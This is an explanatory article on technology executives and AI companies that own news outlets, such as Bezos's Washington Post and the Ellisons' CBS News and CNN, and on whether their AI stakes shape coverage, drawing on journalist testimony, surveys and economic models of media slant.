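# Ownership of news outlets by technology executives and its effect on AI coverage

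## Technology executives who own news outlets, and their stakes in AI

Several people and companies that make money from artificial intelligence (AI) also own news outlets. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, owns The Washington Post. Marc Benioff, who runs the business software company Salesforce, owns Time magazine, and the family of Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software and cloud company Oracle, controls CBS News and CNN. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, bought a daily talk show about technology in April 2026. Critics have long asked what rich newspaper owners with other businesses to protect get for their money. That question now extends to AI, because these outlets report almost daily on an industry in which their owners are heavily invested.

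On November 18, 2026, David Ellison, Larry Ellison's son and the head of Skydance, the parent company of CBS News and CNN, confirmed at a New York Times conference that Elon Musk had become a Skydance shareholder. Manfredi (2026), in *David Ellison Confirms Elon Musk Is a Skydance Shareholder*, put the investment at $1 billion. Musk runs SpaceX, which has absorbed his AI company xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. Both networks therefore cover AI products that belong to one of their parent's investors. Passantino (2026), in *Skydancing Around Musk*, reviewed both networks' reporting and found no instance of either telling its audience about the investment. Spokespeople for the two networks responded that their newsrooms are editorially independent.

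Passantino also saw no obvious sign that either network had softened its coverage of Musk. This is weak evidence that the coverage hadn't changed, because news of the investment was only a month old and a reviewer can spot a missing disclosure far more easily than a story that nobody wrote.

### Stakes, conflicts and slant

An owner's stake is anything the owner stands to gain or lose from coverage of a subject, such as shares in an AI company or a contract to sell that company computing power. An outlet has a conflict of interest when its duty to its readers and its owner's stake may be at odds, whether or not coverage changes. CNN has a conflict of interest over Grok even if all its reports on Grok are impeccable, which is why Bill Grueskin of Columbia Journalism School told Passantino that the networks should name Musk as an investor every time they cover him or his companies. A statement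 of that kind, in or near an article, is called a disclosure.

Slant is a consistent lean in tone, framing or choice of stories, measured against comparable outlets. If every business desk in the country is enthusiastic about a new AI model, the same enthusiasm at a billionaire's paper is not evidence of the owner's influence. Owner-driven slant is the part of an outlet's slant that exists because of who owns it, rather than because of what its readers or journalists prefer. It includes more than the slant that comes from the owner's AI holdings. Early in 2025, for instance, Bezos told the Post's opinion editors to concentrate on "personal liberties and free markets". Editors with those instructions might well favor building more data centers even if Bezos had sold all his Amazon shares.

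Some slant can't be detected from any single article. An outlet can leave out a story, a critic or a fact. Journalists can also censor themselves, avoiding a subject without being told to because they expect the owner to dislike the result. Passantino raised this possibility about Skydance, asking whether reporters would still want to write tough stories about Musk after David Ellison called it "an honor and a privilege" to have Musk as a shareholder.

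Most large American outlets have a news side, which produces reporting, and an opinion side, which produces editorials and commentary. Owners traditionally claim authority over the opinion side. Washingtonian's *The Washington Post Loves Data Centers*, by the former Post media reporter Paul Farhi, describes using the editorial pages to promote an owner's causes as a customary privilege of ownership. When outlets promise editorial independence, meaning that editors decide what to publish without the owner's direction or approval, the promise therefore mainly covers news. Evidence about one side does not apply to the other, and at the Post the two sides have handled data centers quite differently.

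### The owners and their AI interests

Six owners combine a news outlet with a business interest in AI.

| Owner | Outlet | Purchase | Form of control | AI interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Bezos | The Washington Post | 2013, $250 million | Sole owner | Executive chairman and largest shareholder of Amazon, which runs the cloud business Amazon Web Services and holds a stake in the AI developer Anthropic; co-chief executive of Project Prometheus, a private AI start-up that became public knowledge in 2025 |
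| Marc Benioff | Time | 2018, $190 million | Private owner, with his wife Lynne | Chief executive of Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses and has invested in Anthropic |
| Patrick Soon-Shiong | Los Angeles Times | 2018, $500 million, together with The San Diego Union-Tribune | Controlling private owner | Founder of NantWorks, a group of health-technology companies, some of which use AI |
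| The Ellison family | CBS News and CNN, through Skydance | 2025, $8 billion for Paramount; 2026, $81 billion for Warner Bros. Discovery | Controlling family, through voting shares | Larry Ellison is chairman and a major shareholder of Oracle, which builds and rents out data centers for AI |
| OpenAI | TBPN | April 2026; OpenAI announced no price | Corporate owner | Develops and sells AI models |
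| Alibaba | South China Morning Post | 2016, about $266 million | Corporate owner | Sells cloud computing and develops the Qwen family of AI models |

The sums are hard to compare because Bezos bought a newspaper and Benioff a magazine, while the Ellisons spent billions on film studios, streaming services and sports rights as well as two newsrooms.

Bezos has the largest and most direct stake of the private owners. Amazon Web Services owns or leases hundreds of data centers in more than 50 countries, Washingtonian reported, and earns much higher margins than Amazon's retail business. Amazon was then spending about $60 billion on new sites in four American states, some 240 times what Bezos paid for the Post. OpenAI competes with Amazon in AI but is also one of its big customers, and has committed $138 billion over several years to use Amazon's cloud. Bezos therefore gains from growth in AI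 generally, including at companies he does not own. A zoning fight over a data center affects his wealth, as does a proposal to tax data centers or slow their construction.

Benioff and Soon-Shiong bought their outlets personally, as Bezos did. *Media Capture*, a critical survey by the American advocacy group MediaJustice, counts both among the technology billionaires who have reshaped the press. Their AI interests differ from Bezos's. Salesforce sells AI tools to other companies, so Benioff needs business customers to trust the technology. Soon-Shiong made his fortune in biotechnology, and a Los Angeles Times story about chatbots or AI regulation would usually have only a loose connection to his companies. If owners' stakes do drive coverage, the effect should be weaker at his paper than at the Post. Soon-Shiong announced in 2025 that he meant to sell shares in the paper to the public, so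 it may not remain entirely privately owned.

Some outlets belong to a technology company rather than to one of its executives, which removes any separation between the outlet's owner and the company it covers. When OpenAI bought TBPN (Technology Business Programming Network), it acquired a three-hour daily program that regularly discusses OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) promised that the show would keep choosing its own guests and making its own editorial decisions. In the same announcement, OpenAI placed TBPN inside its strategy organization, under the executive Chris Lehane, and welcomed the team's help with OpenAI's communications and marketing. Alibaba, which owns the South China Morning Post, is a Chinese company that depends on the goodwill of the Chinese government. Any bias in the paper's coverage of Chinese AI could therefore come from Alibaba's business interests or from political pressure,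 and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

### How the Ellisons control Skydance

One member of the Ellison family casts the votes, while another holds the fortune in AI. David Ellison's film company, Skydance Media, merged with Paramount, the parent of CBS, in August 2025. Axios' *Larry Ellison's family investing $6 billion into Paramount deal* (2024) attributes about $6 billion of the $8 billion price to the Ellisons and $2 billion to RedBird Capital Partners, a private equity firm. On October 6, 2026, the merged company completed its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, the parent of CNN, and took the name Skydance. *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) puts the price at $81 billion, or nearly $111 billion with debt. CBS News' *Paramount closes $110 billion deal to acquire Warner Bros. Discovery, creating Skydance* (2026) lists CBS News and CNN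 among the businesses that the merger united. A month after the purchase, Skydance (2026) told its shareholders that only YouTube accounts for a larger share of American television viewing.

Paramount Skydance has two classes of stock, and only Class A shares carry votes. Class B shares trade on the Nasdaq exchange. According to the company's *Form 10-K/A*, a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, it had 31.5 million Class A shares and 1.08 billion Class B shares in February 2026. Less than 3 percent of the stock therefore held all the voting power, and David Ellison, as manager of his family's holding companies, counted as controlling all the Class A shares.

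The Warner deal brought in a great deal of outside money without weakening this control, because the company planned to issue non-voting stock to its new backers. After the closing, the Ellisons and RedBird together still held all of the Class A shares, according to *埃里森家族预计出资170亿美元参与华纳兄弟收购交易* (2026), a digest of the company's October filings by the Chinese financial site 东方财富网.

David Ellison is formally the ultimate owner of CBS News and CNN, meaning the person at the top of the chain of companies that controls them. The family first told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasters, that Larry Ellison would be the controlling shareholder of Paramount. In October 2024 it amended the filing to name David instead (Los Angeles Times, *David Ellison, not Larry, to control family's Paramount stake after deal*, 2024). Larry has supplied and guaranteed money.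 His trust originally agreed to buy about $43.9 billion of new shares for the Warner deal, a commitment he personally guaranteed, and then passed its rights on to affiliates and other investors. The family eventually put in about $17 billion.

Business ties between Paramount and Oracle make it hard to accept that the owner of CBS News and CNN has no AI stake himself, only a father who has one. In February 2026 Paramount signed a $330 million contract for Oracle's cloud services, on top of earlier agreements under which it still owed Oracle $101 million. Paramount Skydance reported that its audit committee had approved the new contract after a review that included outside lawyers. Safra Catz, Oracle's executive vice chair, sat on the Paramount board at the time, as did Paul Marinelli, who runs Larry Ellison's investment firm. But Paramount is the customer in these contracts, so it would not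 lose sales if a CNN investigation embarrassed Oracle. Any pressure to go easy on Oracle more likely comes from the family and the board than from the contracts.

Oracle has a large stake in AI. It is building Stargate, a giant data center project, with OpenAI. MediaJustice emphasizes that the family behind those data centers would also own newsrooms responsible for covering them.

### Musk, the Gulf funds and other minority investors

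A minority investor puts money into an outlet's parent company without controlling it. Goswami (2026) broke the news of Musk's purchase on October 22, 2026, in *Elon Musk makes $1 billion investment in Ellison’s Skydance*. Musk almost certainly has no vote, since the Ellisons and RedBird hold all the voting stock. His investment is about one seventeenth of what the Ellisons put into the Warner deal. Calling him an owner of CNN would overstate his role.

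The investment came while Skydance was trying to cut costs and lift its share price, according to the extract in Editor and Publisher's *Elon Musk makes $1 billion investment in Ellison's Skydance*, and David Ellison said that he would be "thrilled" to do more business with Musk. An executive in that position has a reason to keep an investor happy, whether or not that investor has votes. But that same week, Ellison told the conference that HBO Max, another Skydance property, would honor its agreement to stream Alex Gibney's documentary about Musk. Honoring a signed contract does not show much independence, though Ellison could have hedged.

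State funds from the Persian Gulf are far larger minority investors. Under the plan Paramount filed in April 2026, foreign backers would hold 49.5 percent of the merged company's equity. Axios' *Paramount Skydance details foreign funding for Warner Bros. Discovery deal* (2026) listed 15.1 percent for Saudi Arabia, 12.8 percent for the United Arab Emirates and 10.6 percent for Qatar. These funds gave up voting rights, but critics, including Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the FCC, objected that so much money could buy influence behind the scenes. All three governments have also invested in AI, so the worry extends to coverage of AI as well as the Middle East.

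Having so many investors makes coverage harder to predict. Oracle earns money when OpenAI rents more computing power, while Musk's xAI competes with OpenAI for users, so CNN could not please everyone with money in Skydance by taking a consistent line on OpenAI. If owners' stakes affect coverage, the result should be more favorable treatment of particular companies and perhaps harsher treatment of their rivals. General optimism about AI would be a much less clear effect.

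### Powell Jobs, Niel and the case of X

Two other wealthy owners fit this group less clearly than Bezos but are useful for comparison. Laurene Powell Jobs, whose firm Emerson Collective bought a majority of The Atlantic in 2017, is an investor and philanthropist and does not run a technology company. She recently became tied to the Ellisons by investing in Skydance, and she sits on its board. That gives her a financial interest in two other newsrooms, but at most an indirect stake in AI. Xavier Niel, the French telecommunications billionaire, has a clear interest in AI, since he backed the French model developer Mistral and co-founded the research laboratory Kyutai. His control over the newspaper Le Monde is much less clear, because he bought into it in 2010 with two partners and later moved his shares toward a fund meant to protect its independence.

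X, the social network that Musk bought in 2022 when it was called Twitter, falls outside the question because it has no newsroom. Its users write the posts, and Musk has power over them through ranking, moderation and account suspensions. Slant, as defined above, requires editors who choose and frame stories, as well as other outlets to compare them with. Editorial independence also requires editors. The same reasoning excludes TikTok's American business, in which Oracle has a large stake.

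Some critics would reject this boundary between outlets and platforms. *Loss Leaders* (González, 2026) treats X and the Ellisons' networks as two examples of one strategy, in which billionaires accept losses on media properties to protect more valuable businesses. MediaJustice describes ownership of outlets and control of platforms as parts of a single system. They may be right about the politics, but a study of how X ranks posts about Grok would not show whether an editor at CBS News killed a story about Oracle.

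### Three positions on what ownership does

One view, held by González and MediaJustice, is that owners' AI interests shape coverage through direct orders, the choice of editors, or journalists' guesses about what the owner wants. Others hold that owners have little room to tilt coverage of AI, even when they would profit from it, because editors guard their independence and readers punish obvious favoritism. A third group thinks ownership is the wrong focus, because outlets owned by people with AI fortunes are far outnumbered by those that depend on AI companies for advertising, access to sources, and licensing deals, in which an AI company pays to use an outlet's articles.

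## The case that owners' AI interests shape coverage

People who think owners' AI interests shape coverage have to explain why a rich person would keep a news outlet that loses money. González, who works for the American advocacy group Free Press, argued in October 2026 that technology billionaires accept "dubious at best" financial returns from media properties in exchange for improving the image of their more valuable companies, pleasing President Trump, and winning regulatory approvals and government contracts. She compares the outlets to a grocery store's loss leaders, such as chips sold cheaply to bring in customers who then overpay for eggs. Ratings for three CBS News programs fell steeply after the Ellisons took over, and González takes the family's failure to change course as a sign that it does not mind the losses.

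In March 2026, MediaJustice put more weight on the sellers' finances. It argued that technology owners with cash can demand editorial control in exchange for rescuing older media companies that are in debt (Paramount owed nearly $14.6 billion before its merger). MediaJustice also tied the argument to AI more directly than González did. It blamed the owners' data centers for higher utility bills and heavy water use in Black and Latino neighborhoods, and argued that when the same owners cut newsroom costs, they cut reporting on those neighborhoods first.

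Both groups campaign against the owners they write about. Free Press objected to the merger that created Skydance and organized the pressure on Twitter's advertisers that González describes. MediaJustice calls its survey "an organizing tool". Most of their cases are matters of public record, but they picked cases that fit their argument, and neither group checked whether outlets with other kinds of owners changed less. MediaJustice also sometimes relies on thin evidence. It repeats users' complaints that TikTok suppressed posts critical of Trump after Oracle took its stake, citing an NPR story headlined "Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary".

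Much of González's evidence concerns Trump, and little concerns AI. Paramount paid $16 million to settle his lawsuit against CBS, and the Ellisons agreed to install a "bias monitor" at CBS News to win the FCC's approval for their purchase. Her colleague Karr had argued in *A More Perfect Media* in July 2025 that media owners make such concessions because they need things from the government, including permission for mergers and federal contracts for everything from rockets to AI. That motive is plausible, but an owner acting on it would want coverage that pleases the administration, and would care about favorable coverage of AI only where the administration did too. A newsroom could avoid criticizing the president and still report aggressively on data centers.

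### How an owner's interest could reach coverage

Owners may be able to influence coverage through their choice of editor, without intervening in individual stories. Bezos picked Adam O'Neal to run the Post's opinion section in June 2025, and O'Neal said it would be "unapologetically patriotic", according to the progressive site Common Dreams. That October, Paramount Skydance made Bari Weiss editor-in-chief of CBS News. (Weiss founded The Free Press, an online outlet unconnected to González's group.) If appointments like these alter coverage, the change should begin within months of the editor's arrival and affect many subjects at once. Such a change would be easy to find but hard to interpret, since O'Neal's own convictions could produce the same pattern as Bezos's shares in Amazon. A much larger change in coverage of the owner's companies than of other companies would be better evidence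 that the owner's interests were responsible.

Owners also decide what an outlet can afford to cover. The Post laid off about a third of its staff in February 2026, including about 300 journalists. One of them was the reporter who covered Amazon, according to Lowman and Hettinga (2026) in *Weekly Rewind*, a newsletter that campaigns against corporate power. Higgins (2026) called the cuts ideological rather than commercial, because Bezos has about $250 billion and could cover the paper's losses for generations. The paper reportedly lost $100 million in 2024 (Flood, 2026), and at that rate his money would last 2,500 years.

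Still, Bezos's ability to pay for a reporter does not show why he stopped paying. A wish to protect Amazon would not explain why the Post also closed its sports section and cut deeply into foreign news. But anyone can count the stories the paper runs on each subject, and a much larger drop in coverage of technology companies than in the rest of the paper would be suspicious.

Direct orders from an owner are the easiest kind of influence to detect, because the people who receive them may talk. In 2024 Bezos stopped the Post from endorsing Kamala Harris for president. Marcus (2026), a former deputy editor of the editorial page, recounts the episode in *How Jeff Bezos Brought Down the Washington Post*. The decision became public before the election, and staff resigned over it. It shows that Bezos will overrule his editors, but it involved the opinion section and had no direct connection with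 AI.

Testimony from the news side, by contrast, suggests that Bezos did not interfere with coverage of Amazon. Wieczner (2017) reported that he gave the Post's journalists no feedback, even on work critical of the company. After the 2026 layoffs, Geoffrey Fowler, who wrote about technology for the paper, said that nobody there had ever told him not to write about Amazon (quoted in Roush, 2026, *The truth about covering Amazon for Washington Post*). Someone may have given orders that never leaked, but a standing ban on tough Amazon stories would be hard to keep secret in a newsroom of several hundred reporters.

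Any of these routes, or self-censorship, can lead to omissions, and finding them requires comparing outlets. Columbia Journalism Review's *Did The Washington Post pull its punches on Amazon and USPS?* (2018) compares coverage of a Treasury-led review of postal rates, which Trump had ordered largely because of Amazon's contract with the Postal Service. The Wall Street Journal announced changes "Likely to Hit Amazon" in its headline and noted early in its story that the Postal Service delivered up to 45 percent of the company's packages. The Post stressed in its headline that the review was "not just for Amazon" and, after the opening paragraph, did not mention the company again until the end of its story.

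A Post spokesperson said there were "no substantive differences" between the two stories, and the Review's writer, Mathew Ingram, found no evidence that the Post had deliberately favored Amazon. A single pair of stories can't show which paper was slanted, since the Journal writes for investors and may have overemphasized Amazon. The gap would be evidence of owner-driven slant only if it recurred across many stories, always favored the owner, and disappeared on subjects in which the owner has no stake.

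### What journalists report about self-censorship

Ingram also quoted an unnamed Post employee who had admitted to HuffPost doing "less critical thinking about Amazon" than about Facebook, Google or Walmart, out of gratitude for a job that would not exist without Bezos. This is a single anonymous remark from 2018, and the employee may never have covered Amazon. It is interesting mainly because the employee described neither an order nor fear of punishment, so a promise of editorial independence would not have prevented the self-censorship. Such self-censorship leaves almost no trace in print, but a researcher might detect it by checking whether journalists write differently about Amazon after leaving the Post for another employer.

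In 2000 the Pew Research Center and the Columbia Journalism Review surveyed 287 American reporters, editors and news executives about self-censorship. Pew's *Self Censorship* reports that 41 percent had avoided newsworthy stories, softened the tone of stories to benefit their employer, or both. That figure overstates the effect of owners, because respondents thought journalists passed over stories mostly because they were dull or complicated. A closer measure is the 35 percent who said that news harmful to their organization's finances often or sometimes went unreported.

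Local reporters described much more of this pressure than national ones. Thirty-two percent of them had softened a story on their organization's behalf, compared with 15 percent in the national media, the group to which the Post, CBS News and CNN belong. Among respondents who thought journalists ignored stories to protect corporate interests, three-quarters said journalists either got signals from their superiors or anticipated a bad reaction, and only 8 percent thought journalists made the decision entirely on their own. However, 58 percent of all respondents said journalists at least sometimes suspect a conflict of interest when a story simply lacks merit. The survey also predates Bezos's purchase of the Post by 13 years, and it asked about the employer's finances, whereas his main stake is in a separate company.

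The more recent Worlds of Journalism Study surveyed 1,326 American journalists between June and November 2023, asking them to rate influences on their work from 1 (not influential) to 5 (extremely influential). They gave owners 2.34 and editors 3.67, according to *Perceived Influences*, by Němcová Tejkalová, English and colleagues. British journalists rated owners about the same, at 2.28, and Italians much higher, at 3.40. The low American score is evidence against direct interference by owners, but weaker evidence against indirect influence, because a reporter whose owner works through a hand-picked editor will attribute that influence to the editor. Only 8 percent of the Americans approached took part, and they answered before Bezos stopped the Harris endorsement and before the Ellisons bought CBS.

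American journalists rated their own freedom to choose and frame stories at 4.00 out of 5, down from 4.29 in the previous survey round, held between 2012 and 2016. In *Editorial Autonomy and Media Freedom*, Tandoc, Badr and colleagues do not establish why the rating fell, but they show that journalists can feel free at work even when they consider their country's media constrained. Hungarian journalists rated their own freedom to select stories at 4.01 and the freedom of their country's media at 2.56.

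Two international statistics are weak evidence that owners' AI interests shape coverage. In 92 of 180 countries, most people surveyed for the 2025 World Press Freedom Index said that owners "always" or "often" limited editorial independence (Press Council of South Africa, *‘Economic fragility a leading threat’*, 2025). That count includes countries where outlets survive on money from people close to politicians, so it is a poor guide to the influence of American billionaires. The Worlds of Journalism researchers also recorded high rates of self-censorship in many countries, but they asked about it as a protection against threats such as harassment, not about pressure from owners (Slavtcheva-Petkova, Ramaprasad and colleagues, *Safety and Work-related Risks*).

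### A model of the owner's choice

A simple model shows why critics emphasize the difference in size between an outlet and its owner's other holdings. Suppose an owner can choose how far coverage leans toward those holdings. Let s be the amount of slant, where 0 means coverage like that of comparable outlets and 1 means coverage as flattering as the company's press releases. Let k be the dollar value of the owner's stake, and b the fraction of k the owner gains per unit of slant. The owner's total gain is then bks.

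Slant also damages the outlet's reputation, which costs it subscribers, advertisers and staff. The model sets this loss at rs²/2, where r measures how severely the outlet suffers. Squaring s makes a slight lean cheap, because few readers notice it, and a heavy lean expensive. The owner therefore chooses s to maximize

bks − rs²/2.

A little more slant raises the gain at the constant rate bk and the loss at the rising rate rs. The owner stops where the two rates are equal, at bk = rs, so the chosen amount is

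s* = bk/r.

This is a maximum because the second derivative, −r, is negative. Substituting it into the first formula gives a net profit of b²k²/(2r). An owner with twice the stake chooses twice the slant and makes four times the profit from it.

The numbers in the following table are illustrative. They assume that an outlet with coverage as flattering as a press release would lose 250,000 subscribers paying $100 each, or $25 million. Since the loss at s = 1 is r/2, r is $50 million.

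| | Large stake | Small stake | Large stake, little influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the stake (k) | $200 billion | $200 million | $200 billion |
| Share gained per unit of slant (b) | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| Slant chosen | 0.4 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Gain to the stake | $8 million | $8 | $8 |
| Loss to the outlet | $4 million | $4 | $4 |

The first two owners have equally influential outlets. The owner whose outside business is worth about as much as a newspaper has almost nothing to gain from slant, and chooses too little for any reader to detect. The other has a stake a thousand times larger and slants coverage four-tenths of the way to a press release. That owner comes out $4 million ahead even though the outlet loses money, which makes the outlet the kind of loss leader González describes.

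Critics often make a different argument, based on the owner's wealth. 404 Media's *The billionaire is the threat not the solution* contends that 250,000 canceled subscriptions are "not even a rounding error" to Bezos, so readers cannot discipline him. But if Bezos is too rich to notice losing $25 million at the Post, he wouldn't notice gaining $8 million at Amazon either. His fortune lets him ignore the cost of slant without giving him a financial reason to want it. That reason has to come from the size of the gain relative to the loss, which depends on b as much as on k.

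### Whether slant would pay

Outsiders can estimate k from public shareholdings, but b is much harder to estimate and may be close to zero for a single outlet. Amazon's value, for example, depends on its sales, its costs and the judgment of investors who read many other sources. MediaJustice reports that CNN's website has about 441 million visitors a month and its television channel about 1.18 million viewers, while Facebook has more than 3 billion monthly users. It cites these figures to show how powerful the platforms are, but by the same figures, a billionaire who wants to change public opinion about AI would probably get little help from a newspaper. In the third column of the table, where b is a thousand times smaller, the owner with the huge stake behaves exactly like the owner with the small one.

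Audience size matters less if a few readers make the important decisions. The Hightower Lowdown's *Bezos buys a big piece of power* notes that members of Congress, agency heads and lobbyists read the Post first thing in the morning, and that Amazon was seeking a $600 million contract to build a cloud system for the CIA. On that view, b might be large for federal rules on data centers and negligible for Amazon's retail sales. b should also be higher for a story that only one outlet has, because dropping an exclusive investigation may keep the facts from everyone, while one more friendly article about Amazon adds little to the hundreds already published. If so, owners would gain most from leaving stories out, which is also the form of slant that outsiders are least likely to notice.

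Owning an independent newspaper can also hurt the owner's other businesses. The Bulwark's *Jeff Bezos Must Sell the Washington Post*, by a former deputy to the Post's executive editor Martin Baron, describes how Trump attacked Amazon over the paper's coverage during his first term and how Bezos at first refused to give in. Such punishment gives an owner a much stronger financial reason to interfere than a slightly better image for Amazon would. But the slant it encourages is again toward the president.

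The model also leaves out owners who want something other than money. David Maraniss, a longtime Post journalist, told Marcus that Bezos had hoped the paper would bring him "gravitas and grace". Bezos embraced the paper's reporting in his early years as owner (Michigan Public, 2026), and in 2017 it adopted the motto "Democracy Dies in Darkness". An owner who buys a newspaper to win respect has more to lose when readers notice favoritism. In the model, this means a larger r, and doubling r halves the slant. Such motives may not last, as Bezos stopped the Harris endorsement seven years after the Post adopted its motto.

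The model's result that every owner with any stake slants coverage a little follows directly from its assumption that the loss starts at zero and grows slowly, so the first bit of slant costs almost nothing. If interfering at all instead carried a fixed cost of $1 million, perhaps because an editor might resign and explain why, the first owner in the table, who would have made $4 million, would still interfere. The other two, who would have made $4, would not. This version seems more realistic, and it implies that owner-driven slant should appear only where the stake is very large and the outlet has real influence over it. Of the private owners, Bezos comes closest to meeting both conditions.

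Self-censorship does not fit the model at all, because the owner does not choose it. The Post employee who felt grateful to Bezos would have gone easier on Amazon even if Bezos gained nothing and never found out, and that slant would still have resulted from his ownership. Evidence that slant does not benefit owners would therefore undermine González's account of why billionaires buy news outlets, but it would not rule out journalists going easy on their owners' companies.

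## The case that editors and readers hold owners back

People who doubt that owners shape AI coverage argue that even an owner who wants kinder coverage has to contend with journalists who may quit in public, rivals who will print whatever the owner leaves out, and readers who can cancel their subscriptions. Much of their best evidence comes from The Washington Post's reporting on Amazon, because people who wrote and edited it have described how Bezos behaved.

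### Fowler's and Baron's testimony

Geoffrey Fowler wrote about technology for the Post for eight years and told readers in his columns that Bezos owned the paper. He said after the February 2026 layoffs that nobody had ever warned him off Amazon, and he adds in *The truth about covering tech at Bezos's Washington Post* that nobody ever told him Bezos was displeased. He had called Amazon Prime a trap, accused the Alexa speaker of eavesdropping, and complained that Amazon's publishing business punished public libraries. Mediaite's *Tech Reporter at Bezos-Owned Washington Post Blasts Amazon* quotes a column in which he accused the company of "betraying your trust" with misleading ads in its search results. In October 2025, months after Bezos had remade the opinion section, Fowler was still telling readers that Amazon's Prime Day prices had fooled them.

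Fowler had just been through a layoff that he thought was a mistake, so he had little reason to flatter Bezos. But his examples are mostly about shopping, gadgets and privacy, and a column about a smart speaker has little effect on Amazon's cloud business.

Martin Baron, who hired Fowler, was the Post's executive editor from 2012 to 2021. He told Bennett and Kotuby of PBS NewsHour in October 2023 that he had expected to find that Bezos had a hidden agenda but never saw one. *Collision of Power* (Baron, 2023) recounts a White House dinner in June 2017 to which President Trump invited Bezos, Baron and two colleagues. Trump phoned Bezos the next morning to ask that the Post be "more fair to me". Bezos replied that intervening would be inappropriate and that he would feel bad about it all his life. Trump later obstructed Amazon's bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Bezos had therefore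 put his cloud business at some risk by leaving the newsroom alone.

Baron's later criticism of Bezos makes this account more credible. In a statement on the 2026 layoffs, Baron called the order to block the Harris endorsement "gutless" and accused Bezos of currying favor with Trump, yet thanked him for his support in earlier years. However, an executive editor would know about the owner's orders but might never learn which stories reporters had decided not to pursue. Baron also left the year before ChatGPT appeared, so he did not oversee the coverage that followed.

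Neither man's account offers much assurance about the future. Fowler thought his columns had been useful to the Post, and possibly to Bezos, as proof of the paper's independence, but he wondered whether its leaders still wanted that proof. After the layoffs, the paper had no independent technology columnist who covered Amazon critically.

### Professional norms

Journalists' norms discourage owners from interfering, because owners who break them lose staff and attract publicity. Folkenflik (2025) reports in *‘Washington Post’ editorials omit a key disclosure* that the top opinion editor resigned when Bezos narrowed the section to two priorities, and that many prominent columnists also left. Marcus resigned after the publisher, Will Lewis, killed a column she had written about the change. Baron adds that many of the paper's leading journalists lost confidence in Bezos and went to competitors.

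These resignations did not stop Bezos, who found a new editor and got the section he wanted. The threat of quitting may deter an owner, but once journalists quit, the people most likely to resist the next order are gone. The norms may have held better on the news side, where no order about Amazon has come to light. Folkenflik noted in October 2025 that the Post's reporters still routinely disclosed Bezos's interests.

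Much also depends on the executives between the owner and the newsroom. Baron recalls that in December 2019 Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, pressed Fred Ryan, then the publisher, to withdraw his support for Baron and the paper's Russia investigation. Baron kept his job until 2021. Lewis, whom Bezos later appointed publisher, killed Marcus's column.

### Rivals that would publish the story

An owner gains little by killing a story that another outlet runs. Besley and Prat (2005), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, worked out how this protects the press when a government tries to buy silence. Suppose several outlets hold the same damaging story, and any outlet that published it alone would earn $2 million from the extra audience. Each outlet will demand at least $2 million to stay silent, because it could have the story to itself if all the others accept. A government that values silence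 at $10 million would therefore pay $8 million to silence four outlets, but not $12 million to silence six. In general, the government can suppress the story only if silence is worth at least as much to it as the value of an exclusive multiplied by the number of outlets.

An owner can keep a story out of his own newsroom's coverage without bribing anyone, but he has no such power over other outlets. Jeff Bezos could keep a story about an Amazon data center out of The Washington Post, but The New York Times could still run it and would have one fewer competitor for it.

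*Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) gives two cases in which competition between outlets brought out news the American government wanted withheld. When the Nixon administration got a court order to stop the New York Times from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, the Washington Post began publishing them. In 2004 CBS News delayed broadcasting its photographs of prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib at the Pentagon's request. It broadcast them about three weeks after obtaining them, once it learned that The New Yorker was about to publish some of them.

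In both cases a second outlet had the material, but for an exclusive investigation there may not be one. Three television networks refused even the Pentagon Papers before the Post agreed to publish them. Part of Besley and Prat's theory also favors the critics. They expected outlets inside larger business groups to be easier for a government to influence, since it can reward the group's other companies.

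### Reputation

Competition can also restrain owners by helping readers judge quality. Gentzkow and Shapiro imagine two types of outlet, one that always uncovers a story when there is one and another that does so only when it is worth the expense. Readers can't tell which type an outlet is. If a town's only outlet prints nothing, readers don't know whether it missed a story or there was none, so the second type can skip the reporting without harming its reputation. If an outlet of the first type enters the market, readers see the story there and learn that the other outlet missed it. The second type then has a reason to do the reporting, provided the cost isn't too high.

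The same reasoning applies to an outlet that skips a story to please its owner. Gentzkow and Shapiro cite Crédit Mobilier, a nineteenth-century bribery scandal that implicated mainly Republican congressmen. Republican newspapers at first dismissed the charges as lies, but eventually reported as many of the key facts as Democratic papers did. Gentzkow and Shapiro are less sure that competition corrects subtle spin, because a rival can't expose it as clearly as a missing fact. A friendly headline about data centers would be this kind of spin.

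*Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) also considers owners who care about persuading people as well as about profit. If readers want accurate news and one outlet slants its coverage, a rival can take its whole audience by slanting slightly less. The two outlets keep undercutting each other this way until neither slants at all, even when both owners favor the same side. With only one outlet, an owner who cares enough about persuasion will slant the news at a loss. But even an owner with no interest in profit would not slant it completely, because readers would leave and there would be nobody to persuade.

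Losing influence is more likely than losing money to restrain a very rich owner. Bezos can afford to lose subscribers, but he can't influence people who have stopped reading. This restraint depends, however, on readers knowing how far each outlet leans before they choose one, and they can't tell that an outlet has left out a story unless they see it elsewhere.

### Readers' own beliefs

Readers may not want accuracy above all. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers dislike blatant slant but also dislike news that contradicts their beliefs. Let d be the facts, m what readers already believe, and s the slant, so that the newspaper reports d + s. A reader's displeasure is then

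cs² + f(d + s − m)²,

where c measures the dislike of slant and f the dislike of contradiction. A newspaper can charge most when this displeasure is smallest. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

s = f(m − d)/(c + f).

Suppose a data center will add $10 a month to household electricity bills, but readers believe it will add $30. If readers dislike slant as much as they dislike having their beliefs contradicted, a newspaper does best by slanting its story to suggest a $20 increase. A second newspaper with the same readers would choose the same slant and compete on price. When readers disagree, rival newspapers move toward opposite extremes, although someone who reads both can still get an accurate picture.

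If readers hold owners back, a general newspaper should face pressure against flattering AI coverage. Fowler cites the Pew Research Center's finding that half of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. An owner who ordered favorable stories about AI would be going against many readers' views. But critical coverage at the Post would then be weak evidence of its independence from Bezos, since worried readers would reward such coverage anyway.

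### The canceled subscriptions at the Post

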